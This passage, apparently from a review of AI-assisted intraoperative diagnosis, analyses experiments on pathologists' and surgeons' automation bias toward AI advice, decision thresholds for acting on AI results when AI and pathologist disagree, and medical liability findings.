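The experts also fixed 29 wrong answers by following correct advice. Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the average error fell by a statistically significant 2.4 percentage points with AI. Both results are possible because most changes did not cross the 25% line. An expert who moves from 70% to 60% when the true value is 55% becomes more accurate without changing the decision about sequencing.

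No group assessed the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 answers might have changed in the same way on a second look anyway. The AI round also always came second, so practice may have contributed to the overall gain.

### Larger errors under the countdown

The countdown did not change how often pathologists abandoned a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. But with only 19 cases in each group, the true rate under time pressure could have been anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate without it.

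When experts gave in to wrong AI advice, their errors were on average 8.4 percentage points larger under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference formally, and the individual errors varied so much that a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.2. These 38 cases are therefore weak evidence that time pressure generally makes such errors worse.

There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown (p = 0.005).

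This reliance may have been reasonable. The experts did worse under the countdown when working alone, but their average error hardly changed when they had AI. Their error was lower with AI and a ten-second limit than with no AI and no time limit. Pathologists who are short of time may therefore benefit most from good advice but also be more vulnerable to bad advice. However, the AI's apparent protection against the effects of time pressure was not statistically significant.

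### The final estimate as a weighted average

The 2026 analysis treats the expert's final estimate as a mixture of two numbers:

F = (1 − w) · I + w · A

The expert's initial estimate is I, the AI's estimate is A, the expert's final estimate is F, and the weight the expert gives the advice is w. If the expert ignores the AI, w is 0, and if the expert copies it, w is 1. Anchoring is the pull towards a number that someone has just seen.

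Rosbach and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to all 560 estimates, allowing for differences between participants. They did not force the two weights to add up to 1, but the fitted weights nearly did, at 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20%, correctly below the 25% line, and the AI's estimate is 40%. With w = 0.44, the expert's final estimate is 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.8%. The expert has moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate but is now on the wrong side of the line.

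Pathologists gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. In the example, the higher weight raises the final estimate only from 28.2% to 29.6%. For a sample near a threshold, getting wrong advice matters much more than relying on it more heavily under time pressure.

The experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Even a weight of 0.30 would bring the expert in the example to 26%, still just over the threshold.

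These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the advice and looked at the image again would also tend to move towards the true value. Since the AI's estimates tend towards the true value, the analysis would attribute part of that movement to the AI. This could also explain some of the difference in weight between good and bad advice. A second round without AI would have shown how much to subtract.

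### Experience and confidence

To compare participants, Rosbach and colleagues calculated a reliance score for each estimate:

r = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

They then estimated how the score varied with experience and confidence:

r = 0.51 − 0.06E − 0.03C₁ + 0.08C₂

E is the expert's experience, from 0 for less than five years to 3 for more than 15. C₁ and C₂ are the expert's confidence in the first estimate and the AI-aided one, both on a scale from 0 to 4. For someone with middling confidence both times (C₁ = C₂ = 2), the predicted score is 0.61 with less than five years of experience and 0.43 with more than 15. The figure for the least experienced group is uncertain because only two of the 28 participants were in it.

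The score also measures inconsistency. An expert who ignores the AI's estimate of 40% but changes their own from 20% to 25% on a second look scores 0.25, and so does one who moves away from the advice, from 20% to 10%. Experienced pathologists may score lower partly because their estimates are more consistent. The link with C₂ is also hard to interpret, because confidence could make experts rely more on the AI, or they could feel more confident after settling on an answer close to the AI's.

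Experiments with radiologists support the finding on experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The paper reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

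In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms misled only the less experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable in both conditions.

Experience can also lead clinicians to reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors looking for early cancer in the oesophagus. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it. A hospital that gives AI output only to its most senior staff may therefore reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

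### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

If an expert's first answer is wrong and the AI makes a similar mistake, the advice does not overturn the expert's answer, so the 7% rate does not include such cases. But the agreement may make the expert surer of the wrong answer, an effect researchers call false confirmation.

Rosbach and colleagues studied confirmation bias by comparing two groups of estimates in which the expert was wrong both before and after seeing the AI's answer. In the first group of 78 estimates, the expert's first answer, the AI's answer and the expert's final answer were all too high or all too low by more than five percentage points, and the AI's answer was within 15 points of the expert's first. In the second group of 139, the AI's answer was further from the expert's first.

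| | AI close to the expert's wrong answer | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The higher confidence is a particular concern during surgery, when a pathologist who has doubts can defer the diagnosis or ask for more tissue. If the AI seems to confirm a wrong diagnosis, the pathologist is more likely to phone it to the surgeon instead.

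The weights are less convincing. When the two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell which one the final answer followed. The investigators also included only cases where the final answer was wrong, which left out experts who corrected their mistake even though the AI had agreed with them. Their analysis therefore describes errors that survived the second reading, but does not show how many of them the agreement caused.

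They also concluded that time pressure weakened this bias. Each extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate left the final estimate 0.65 points further from the AI's without the countdown, and 0.56 points further with it. But an expert who always moved 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate would also produce the 0.65, and one who always moved 44% of the way would produce the 0.56. The apparent weakening may simply be the greater reliance on AI under time pressure, measured another way.

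### Pathologists who name a diagnosis

In two other experiments, pathologists chose a diagnosis instead of a percentage, which is closer to most intraoperative consultations. The larger one, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), covers 5,264 AI-aided readings. In 477 of them, the pathologist's diagnosis changed from wrong to right. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, with these results:

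| Pathologist's diagnosis when the AI was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Same as the AI's, after a correct diagnosis without it | 12 |
| Same as the AI's, after a wrong diagnosis without it | 81 |
| Wrong in another way | 1 |

The 12 overturned diagnoses are 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the 120 readings with wrong advice. In those 120, at most 39 of the pathologists' unaided diagnoses could have been correct, so wrong advice overturned at least 31% of the correct ones. Automation bias can therefore look negligible or common in the same experiment, depending on the denominator. The rate across all readings is low mainly because the AI was usually right, and it might be wrong much more often at a hospital whose samples differ from the training data.

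In 81 readings, pathologists who had been wrong without AI made the same mistake as the AI when they had its advice. Such errors were nearly seven times as common as those the AI introduced. The advice may not have caused these 81 errors, but it gave the pathologists no reason to look again.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues had eight pathologists read 115 slides of larynx biopsies. Unlike Rosbach and colleagues, they randomly assigned which pathologists started with AI. With AI, the pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%.

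The AI's sensitivity implies that it missed six of the 39 cancers. Eight pathologists read each of the six slides, which makes 48 readings with wrong advice. They recognised the cancer in 29 readings and missed it in 19. In five of those 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the cancer without AI.

The software showed a low confidence score on the screen for all six wrong diagnoses. Less experienced pathologists still followed some of these diagnoses and called a cancer a mild abnormality or normal tissue. Two specialists also missed cancers, but their mistake was less harmful because they chose high-grade dysplasia, the diagnosis closest to cancer. The pathologists also rejected correct advice, calling a lesion high-grade dysplasia on slides where the AI had recognised cancer, usually with a high confidence score.

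### From a website to an operation

None of these experiments involved a patient on the operating table or a surgeon waiting for an answer, so the 7% rate could be higher or lower during actual operations.

Real responsibility might reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found less evidence of this bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Rosbach and colleagues' participants were doing a familiar task, but they had no information about the patient and nobody would act on their answers. A pathologist reading a frozen section has that information, and the surgeon can object to a diagnosis that doesn't fit.

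The order in which information arrives could have the opposite effect. Rosbach and colleagues' participants always made their first estimate without AI advice. In brain surgery, the AI reading of a Raman image can arrive before the frozen section, so the pathologist might see it before forming an opinion and have no earlier answer to defend. The hospital would also have no record of a correct first answer, so it could not count how often pathologists abandoned one after seeing the AI's reading.

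An expert estimating a percentage can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. This isn't possible for a pathologist choosing between a metastasis and a lymphoma, who may instead become less certain and defer the diagnosis. Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had to enter a number, so the experiment could not show whether wrong advice leads to more deferrals.

The countdown was also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of specimens. For frozen sections, a surgeon waiting for the diagnosis adds to the pressure, but the pathologist normally has more than ten seconds to read the slide.

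### Experiments with surgeons

*Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* (Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that marks the pancreas and nearby blood vessels during stomach cancer surgery. Twenty surgeons watched recorded operations, so their choices didn't affect any patients.

In the first test, surgeons watched a short clip and drew the line where they would cut, then did the same with the AI's marks on the clip. Three experts rated the safety of the lines without knowing which were drawn with AI. The odds of an unsafe line were 75% lower with AI. But the surgeons always saw the marked version second, so a second look at the same case may explain part of the improvement.

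The second test used different videos with and without AI. Surgeons found an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner on average with the AI's marks. They identified it correctly every time in both conditions, so the test doesn't show how the marks affect errors.

The AI's marks were often imprecise. The investigators scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with an expert's outline by the total area the two covered. A perfect match scores 1, but the AI's outlines of the artery scored only 0.28. Surgeons apparently benefited from a rough indication of where to look. The investigators did not analyse misleading marks separately, so it is unclear how often surgeons would have followed one into the wrong tissue.

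Another experiment suggests that surgeons can be too accepting of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes how Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to judge chatbots' answers to 15 difficult heart surgery cases. After seeing experts' reference answers, the surgeons withdrew their approval in 7.57% of ratings and changed from disapproval to approval in only 2.59%. The surgeons rated written advice but did not use it in operations. In the Claire trial, by contrast, surgeons passed over most of the software's correct marks.

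*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may accept incorrect AI recommendations without enough scrutiny. It does not report how often this happens in the operating room.

### Remedies and their measured effects

A common proposal is that clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but does not report the size of the effect. Casu, chief medical officer of a pathology software company, calls it only a "plausible strategy" for pathologists. No published experiment appears to have compared pathologists who committed first with those who saw the AI's answer immediately.

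Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays answered first, but their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how much worse the errors would otherwise have been.

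Explanations are another possible remedy, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance. They help when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. The effort needed to overrule the AI may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. The participants were not clinicians, but the result is a reason to make rejecting an output as quick as accepting it.

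Developers can also have the software abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 hospital clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of severe breathing difficulty. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. The table covers the conditions that the AI usually got wrong.

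| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI had abstained | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention almost eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used decision support software before missed only slightly more needed treatments than they did without AI. This result was exploratory, and these clinicians also differed from the others in age and training.

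The test favored abstention because the investigators used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Hospital software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would still show some of the wrong ones.

These results cast doubt on the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' estimate, because a pathologist who knows that an AI has referred a slide may read it differently than if no AI had been involved. The effect could be smaller for referred lymph node slides, however, because the pathologist has only one question to answer. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians still saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the one without a prediction.

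## When to act on the output, and what to do when AI and pathologist disagree

A surgeon can be right to act on an AI result that is probably wrong if a needless cut does much less harm than a missed cancer. If the cut would do more harm than the missed cancer, the surgeon can be right not to act even on a result that is probably correct. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula that gives the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm on average.

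### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of acting if the patient has the disease, and H the harm of acting if the patient does not. Acting is the better choice when its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

p > H / (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the right-hand side as 1 / (1 + B/H), which is equal to the form above and shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. B is the average benefit across all patients with the disease, including those the treatment does not help. The average benefit of shaving is lower if some shaves fail to clear the margin or some women would never have had a second operation.

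The formula assumes that the doctor has to decide now, with no further test available, and that the value of each outcome does not depend on how probable the disease is. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the second assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event they want to prevent, such as a new blood clot. Tissue diagnosis mostly avoids this problem because pathologists define cancer by what they find in the tissue, not by what later happens to the patient.

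### A breast shave and a brain resection

The values in these two examples are illustrative. Suppose losing a few cubic centimetres of healthy breast tissue counts as 1 unit of harm, and shaving a diseased margin brings 10 units of benefit on average, mainly by sparing some women a second operation. Cutting is then justified when the chance of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%. Surgeons in the Claire trial would have been justified in cutting where they judged a margin suspicious, because those calls were correct 13.2% of the time. Cutting at every mark in the software's ordinary display would not have been justified, because only 5.7% of marked margins were diseased.

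In a brain operation for suspected lymphoma, the surgeon has to decide whether to stop without resecting the tumour. If it is lymphoma, stopping spares the patient an unnecessary resection, which counts here as 1 unit of benefit. If it is a glioblastoma, stopping leaves the tumour in place and the patient needs a second brain operation, which counts as 4 units of harm. The threshold for stopping is therefore a 4/5, or 80%, probability of lymphoma.

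Suppose an AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both settings, and 10% of the cases have the disease. Among 1,000 cases, the system correctly flags 90 of the 100 with the disease and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 without it. A positive result is therefore right half the time.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Threshold | Probability after a positive result | Better choice |
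|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a breast shave | 1 | 10 | 9% | 50% | Cut |
| Stop a brain resection | 4 | 1 | 80% | 50% | Carry on |

A hospital might therefore find that its breast surgeons follow AI diagnoses far more often than its neurosurgeons do, even though the software is equally accurate for both groups and both use it sensibly.

The answer for the breast depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If the benefit were 5 units instead of 10, the threshold would be 17%, and the Claire surgeons' average call would not have justified a shave. At 20 units, the threshold would be 4.8%. Even a margin picked at random in that trial had a 4.9% chance of being diseased, so surgeons could have justified shaving the whole cavity.

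Patients also differ in how much they mind each outcome. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a factor for the weight a patient gives to the harm of treatment. If a woman minds losing breast tissue twice as much as the example assumes, her threshold is 2/12, or 17%. The surgeon would have to ask about her preferences before the operation, because she is under anaesthetic when the AI result arrives.

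Few surgeons work any of this out during an operation. *How do physicians decide to treat* notes that doctors usually weigh benefit and harm by intuition. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the thresholds doctors act on often differ from the calculated ones.

### The AI result is lymphoma, the frozen section result is glioma

Suppose a patient's scan fits either lymphoma or glioma. The AI classifies the tissue as lymphoma, but the pathologist reads the frozen section as glioma. The surgeon can combine the two results using likelihood ratios. Each result's ratio is the chance of that result if the patient has lymphoma, divided by the chance of it if the patient has glioma. The rates below are again illustrative.

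| Result | Chance if lymphoma | Chance if glioma | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: lymphoma | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| Frozen section: glioma | 20% | 95% | 0.21 |

The AI's rates are slightly worse than those published for RapidLymphoma. The 20% is close to the share of lymphomas that pathologists missed in the same trial (4 of 18). Pathologists' general accuracy would be a poor guide here because lymphomas are unusually hard for them to diagnose. *Intraoperative Touch Imprint Cytology of Brain Neoplasms* cites a series of 2,156 cases in which only 2.7% of diagnoses were discrepant, but lymphomas were among the main types with discrepant diagnoses.

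The calculation uses odds, which are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4:

odds after both results = odds before × LR(AI) × LR(frozen section)

We can multiply the two ratios if the errors are independent, meaning that among patients with the same tumour, the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the pathologist is wrong. The combined ratio is then 19 × 0.21, or 4. The last column of the next table shows the result if the pathologist had also diagnosed lymphoma, assuming that pathologists do so in 80% of lymphomas and 5% of gliomas.

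| Probability of lymphoma before surgery | After the AI result alone | After the disagreement | If both results were lymphoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 31% | 97% |
| 30% | 89% | 63% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% | Over 99% |

Despite the disagreement, lymphoma is more likely than it was before surgery, because the AI's result is the stronger evidence in this example. But its probability reaches the 80% needed to stop only if the scan had already made lymphoma as likely as glioma. For the patient who started at 30%, the AI's result alone would have raised the probability above 80%, and the pathologist's reading brings it back below.

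### When both readings depend on the same poor sample

Both the AI and the pathologist are more likely to misread a small, crushed or bloody sample. Suppose that in such samples, the AI classifies 80% of lymphomas and 30% of gliomas as lymphoma, while the pathologist reads 40% of lymphomas and 80% of gliomas as glioma. If the AI reports lymphoma and the pathologist reports glioma, the likelihood ratios for lymphoma are 2.7 and 0.5, and their product is 1.3 instead of 4. A patient whose probability of lymphoma was 30% beforehand would now have a 36% probability instead of 63%, so the surgeon would learn little from the two results combined.

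Shared causes of error are even more misleading when the two results agree. In the table, agreement raises the probability of lymphoma from 10% to 97%. This assumes that the AI and the pathologist err independently, so that both mistake a glioma for lymphoma in only 0.25% of gliomas (5% of 5%). If the pathologist also misread half of the gliomas that the AI misread, both would be wrong in 2.5% of gliomas. The probability of lymphoma would then be 77%, and the surgeon should not stop on that evidence.

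Steroids can also make both the AI and the pathologist wrong, because they can destroy the lymphoma cells that both readings depend on. *Diagnostic yield of intraoperative frozen sections obtained through robot-assisted stereotactic biopsy* describes 87 patients. Of the 26 with lymphoma, ten had taken steroids before the biopsy. Pathologists read the frozen section from one of these ten as inflammation. In another, they found no tumour in the first sample but found it in a later one. An AI analysing the same tissue might well have made the same mistakes.

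How many sources of error the AI and the pathologist share depends on what the AI examines. LGNet, the system in *A multicenter proof-of-concept study on deep learning-based intraoperative discrimination*, analyses the frozen section slide. It separated lymphoma from glioma well in external tests (areas under the curve of 0.965 and 0.972), but ice damage on the slide affects both LGNet and the pathologist. A Raman system avoids ice damage by using fresh tissue, but a piece taken from beside the pathologist's sample can also miss the tumour.

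LGNet's developers also combined its output with the pathologists' diagnoses and found a modest further improvement. If developers fit such a combination to cases where they have the AI's output, the pathologist's opinion and the final diagnosis, it can account for errors that the AI and the pathologist share, which simple multiplication ignores.

### Another sample, another reader, or waiting

In a later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a doctor should order another test before deciding whether to treat. If the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, the doctor should not treat, and if it is above an upper threshold, the doctor should treat without further tests. Another test is worthwhile when the probability falls between the two.

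Suppose that another tissue sample would give the right answer in 90% of lymphomas and 90% of gliomas, and that the extra minutes and the small risk of bleeding cost 0.05 units. If carrying on with the resection has a value of 0, the alternatives have these values:

stop now: pB − (1 − p)H

take another sample, then decide: 0.9pB − 0.1(1 − p)H − 0.05

With B = 1 and H = 4, taking another sample is the best choice when the probability of lymphoma is between about 35% and 96%. The patient who started at 30% is at 63% after the disagreement and should have another sample taken. So should the patient at 80%, even though the simple threshold would allow the surgeon to stop. The patient at 31% is just below the range, so the surgeon would carry on as for a glioma, but many surgeons would sensibly sample again so close to the limit.

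The second sample should come from a different part of the tumour, since otherwise it may have the same defect as the first. Even then it may not help. In one patient in the biopsy series, four frozen sections were negative, and doctors identified a T-cell lymphoma only after genetic testing.

A second reader is more useful when the tissue is good but hard to interpret. *Intraoperative Diagnosis of Central Nervous System Tumors* describes a medulloblastoma that pathologists reported as a probable low-grade astrocytoma, although the scan had raised the possibility of medulloblastoma. When they looked again, they recognised the immature round cells and found a dividing cell they had missed. They partly blamed time pressure. An AI result that contradicts the pathologist could prompt such a second look during the operation, while the result can still change the surgery. A second pathologist who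 reads the slide before hearing the AI's result gives the surgeon a more independent opinion.

If the diagnosis remains uncertain, the surgeon can do a limited resection, removing the parts of the tumour that are easy to reach and leaving those near important structures. This makes most sense when the tumour is pressing on the brain and the patient needs relief whatever the diagnosis. For a small, deep tumour that causes no pressure, a limited resection may expose the patient to the risks of surgery for little benefit.

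The surgeon can also close and wait for permanent histopathology. The 4 units of harm in the example apply to a patient who can have a second operation if the tumour turns out to be a glioma. For someone too frail for a second operation, the harm might be 9 units, and the surgeon would then need to be 90% sure of lymphoma before stopping.

According to Pan, the surgeon or pathologist should override the AI in situations such as a poor image, a confidence score below a validated threshold, missing information, or a result that conflicts with the anatomy, with guidelines or with the patient's goals. He also wants hospitals to record every override and what happened to the patient afterwards. With these records of disagreements, a hospital could replace the invented rates in the tables above with its own.

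### What clinicians say about trust, and what they do

Most surgeons in recent surveys view AI favorably but have rarely used it. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surveyed 53 surgeons from 19 countries. Forty (75.5%) were confident about relying on clinically validated AI tools during surgery, but 42 (79.2%) had never used any. Neither answer varied significantly with experience.

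On a scale from 1 to 5, the surgeons rated software that recognises anatomy as more useful (4.57) than software that guides decisions (3.51). The examples were still images from oesophageal operations, not tissue diagnoses, and the investigators began recruiting at a course on minimally invasive surgery, where enthusiasm for new technology was probably above average. A larger survey of 650 emergency surgeons, *Surgeons’ perspectives on artificial intelligence to support clinical decision-making*, found both enthusiasts and sceptics, and younger surgeons did not seem to trust AI more than older ones.

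Surveys of pathologists mostly concern ordinary laboratory work. In *Perception of Pathologists in Poland of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 68 pathologists gave AI results a median trust score of 7 out of 10, although more than half had never used AI. Pathologists may trust AI more selectively once they have experience with it. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* surveyed eight pathologists who had each reported at least 50 biopsies with AI. All eight felt confident using it, but only five found its output on tumour grade easy to interpret.

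Clinicians' responses to an AI can change a great deal as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the scans the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to check them less carefully. The rejection rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Surgeons who now ignore most of an AI's marks could likewise become more accepting within a year or two, which could make their decisions better or worse.

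### Who signs, and who is blamed

Patients and the public want a pathologist to be responsible for the diagnosis. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, 97% of 1,518 people supported cancer diagnosis by a pathologist using AI, while 24% supported diagnosis by AI alone. *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* found that 122 of 130 patients would be comfortable with AI-assisted reading of a prostate biopsy if a pathologist remained responsible for the final report.

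At the Princess Máxima Center, the pathologist combines the DNA result with the frozen section and is therefore responsible for the diagnosis given to the surgeon. With Claire, the surgeon gets no pathologist's report during the operation and is solely responsible for deciding whether to cut or close. Developers have carried little of the legal risk so far. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the law in the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold them liable.

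Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who wrongly overrules a correct AI is in a worse legal position than one who makes the same mistake without AI. Nearly all of this evidence comes from radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. For the brain bleed, the results were:

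| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports 652 jurors for one case and 682 for the other, or about 130 per version. With groups of this size, the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, but the jump to nearly 75% probably isn't.

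The order of reading also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a March 2026 experiment with 282 participants. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty. The share was 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A pathologist who records an opinion before seeing the AI's might gain similar protection, but nobody appears to have tested this with a frozen section.

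Fear of blame can push doctors towards needless treatment. In the breast example, suppose a surgeon gives avoiding a lawsuit over a missed cancer that the AI had marked the same weight as the patient's benefit from removing it. The benefit of cutting then doubles from 10 units to 20, and the threshold falls from 9% to 4.8%. At that threshold, the surgeon would cut at every mark in Claire's ordinary display. Grayson Baird, an investigator in both juror experiments, makes a similar point about radiology, where he expects patients to face extra tests and anxiety.

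The legal position may differ when the AI contradicts standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and then harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German participants, including 248 physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The case involved the dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer.

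When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable if the doctor accepted the advice (5.45 on a scale from 1 to 7) than if the doctor rejected it (4.74). German physicians rated both decisions higher, with a similar gap (6.03 and 5.31). When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, every group rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

The frozen section is standard care during an operation. By analogy, a surgeon who follows the pathologist instead of a new AI system might face no special penalty, even if the AI turns out to have been right. This is uncertain because no second doctor contradicted the AI in any of these experiments, and choosing a chemotherapy dose is very different from making a decision during brain surgery.

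### Where no pathologist is available

Many hospitals have no pathologist who can read a brain tumour during surgery. The best argument for letting surgeons there use AI alone is that they would otherwise often have no tissue diagnosis until after the operation. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues expect DNA sequencing to make the most difference in such hospitals. They estimate that the smallest sequencer costs about $3,000 and that the cost per patient is $700 to $1,200. They see an opportunity for poorer countries, where most of the world's children live. Hou and colleagues criticise the usual laboratory process as slow and resource-intensive.

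Surgeons can also learn to operate some of the equipment quickly. In *The feasibility and accuracy of real-time intra-operative confocal tissue diagnosis*, five trainee doctors used a microscope scanner during brain and spine surgery after 10 to 20 minutes of instruction, and all found it easy. The images were good for telling tumour from normal tissue, but the laboratory was still needed to identify the type of tumour more reliably.

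Someone who can run the machine may not be able to judge its result. A pathologist notices when a sample is crushed, comes from the wrong place or contains too little tumour. In the Sturgeon operations, pathologists also helped to choose which tissue to sequence. A surgeon without this help would probably get more abstentions, and would have no frozen section to rely on when they occurred. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues, despite their enthusiasm, say that someone must still interpret the DNA result alongside the scan and the patient's history.

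The treatment threshold suggests where AI alone might be acceptable. After a needle biopsy, a surgeon may only want to know whether the needle has reached the tumour. A wrong answer could mean repeating the biopsy, which is unpleasant and carries some risk, but a surgeon with no answer runs the same risk of closing with useless tissue. Abandoning a resection requires more certainty. In the lymphoma example, the AI result alone raises the probability of lymphoma from 10% to 68%, well short of the 80% needed to stop.

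In doubtful cases, a pathologist in another city could still give a second opinion from the digital images, if the connection is reliable and someone is on call. The hospital would also have to send tissue from every patient for permanent histopathology and compare the results with the AI's. Otherwise, the surgeons might not discover for years that the software was less accurate on their patients than in the published trials.
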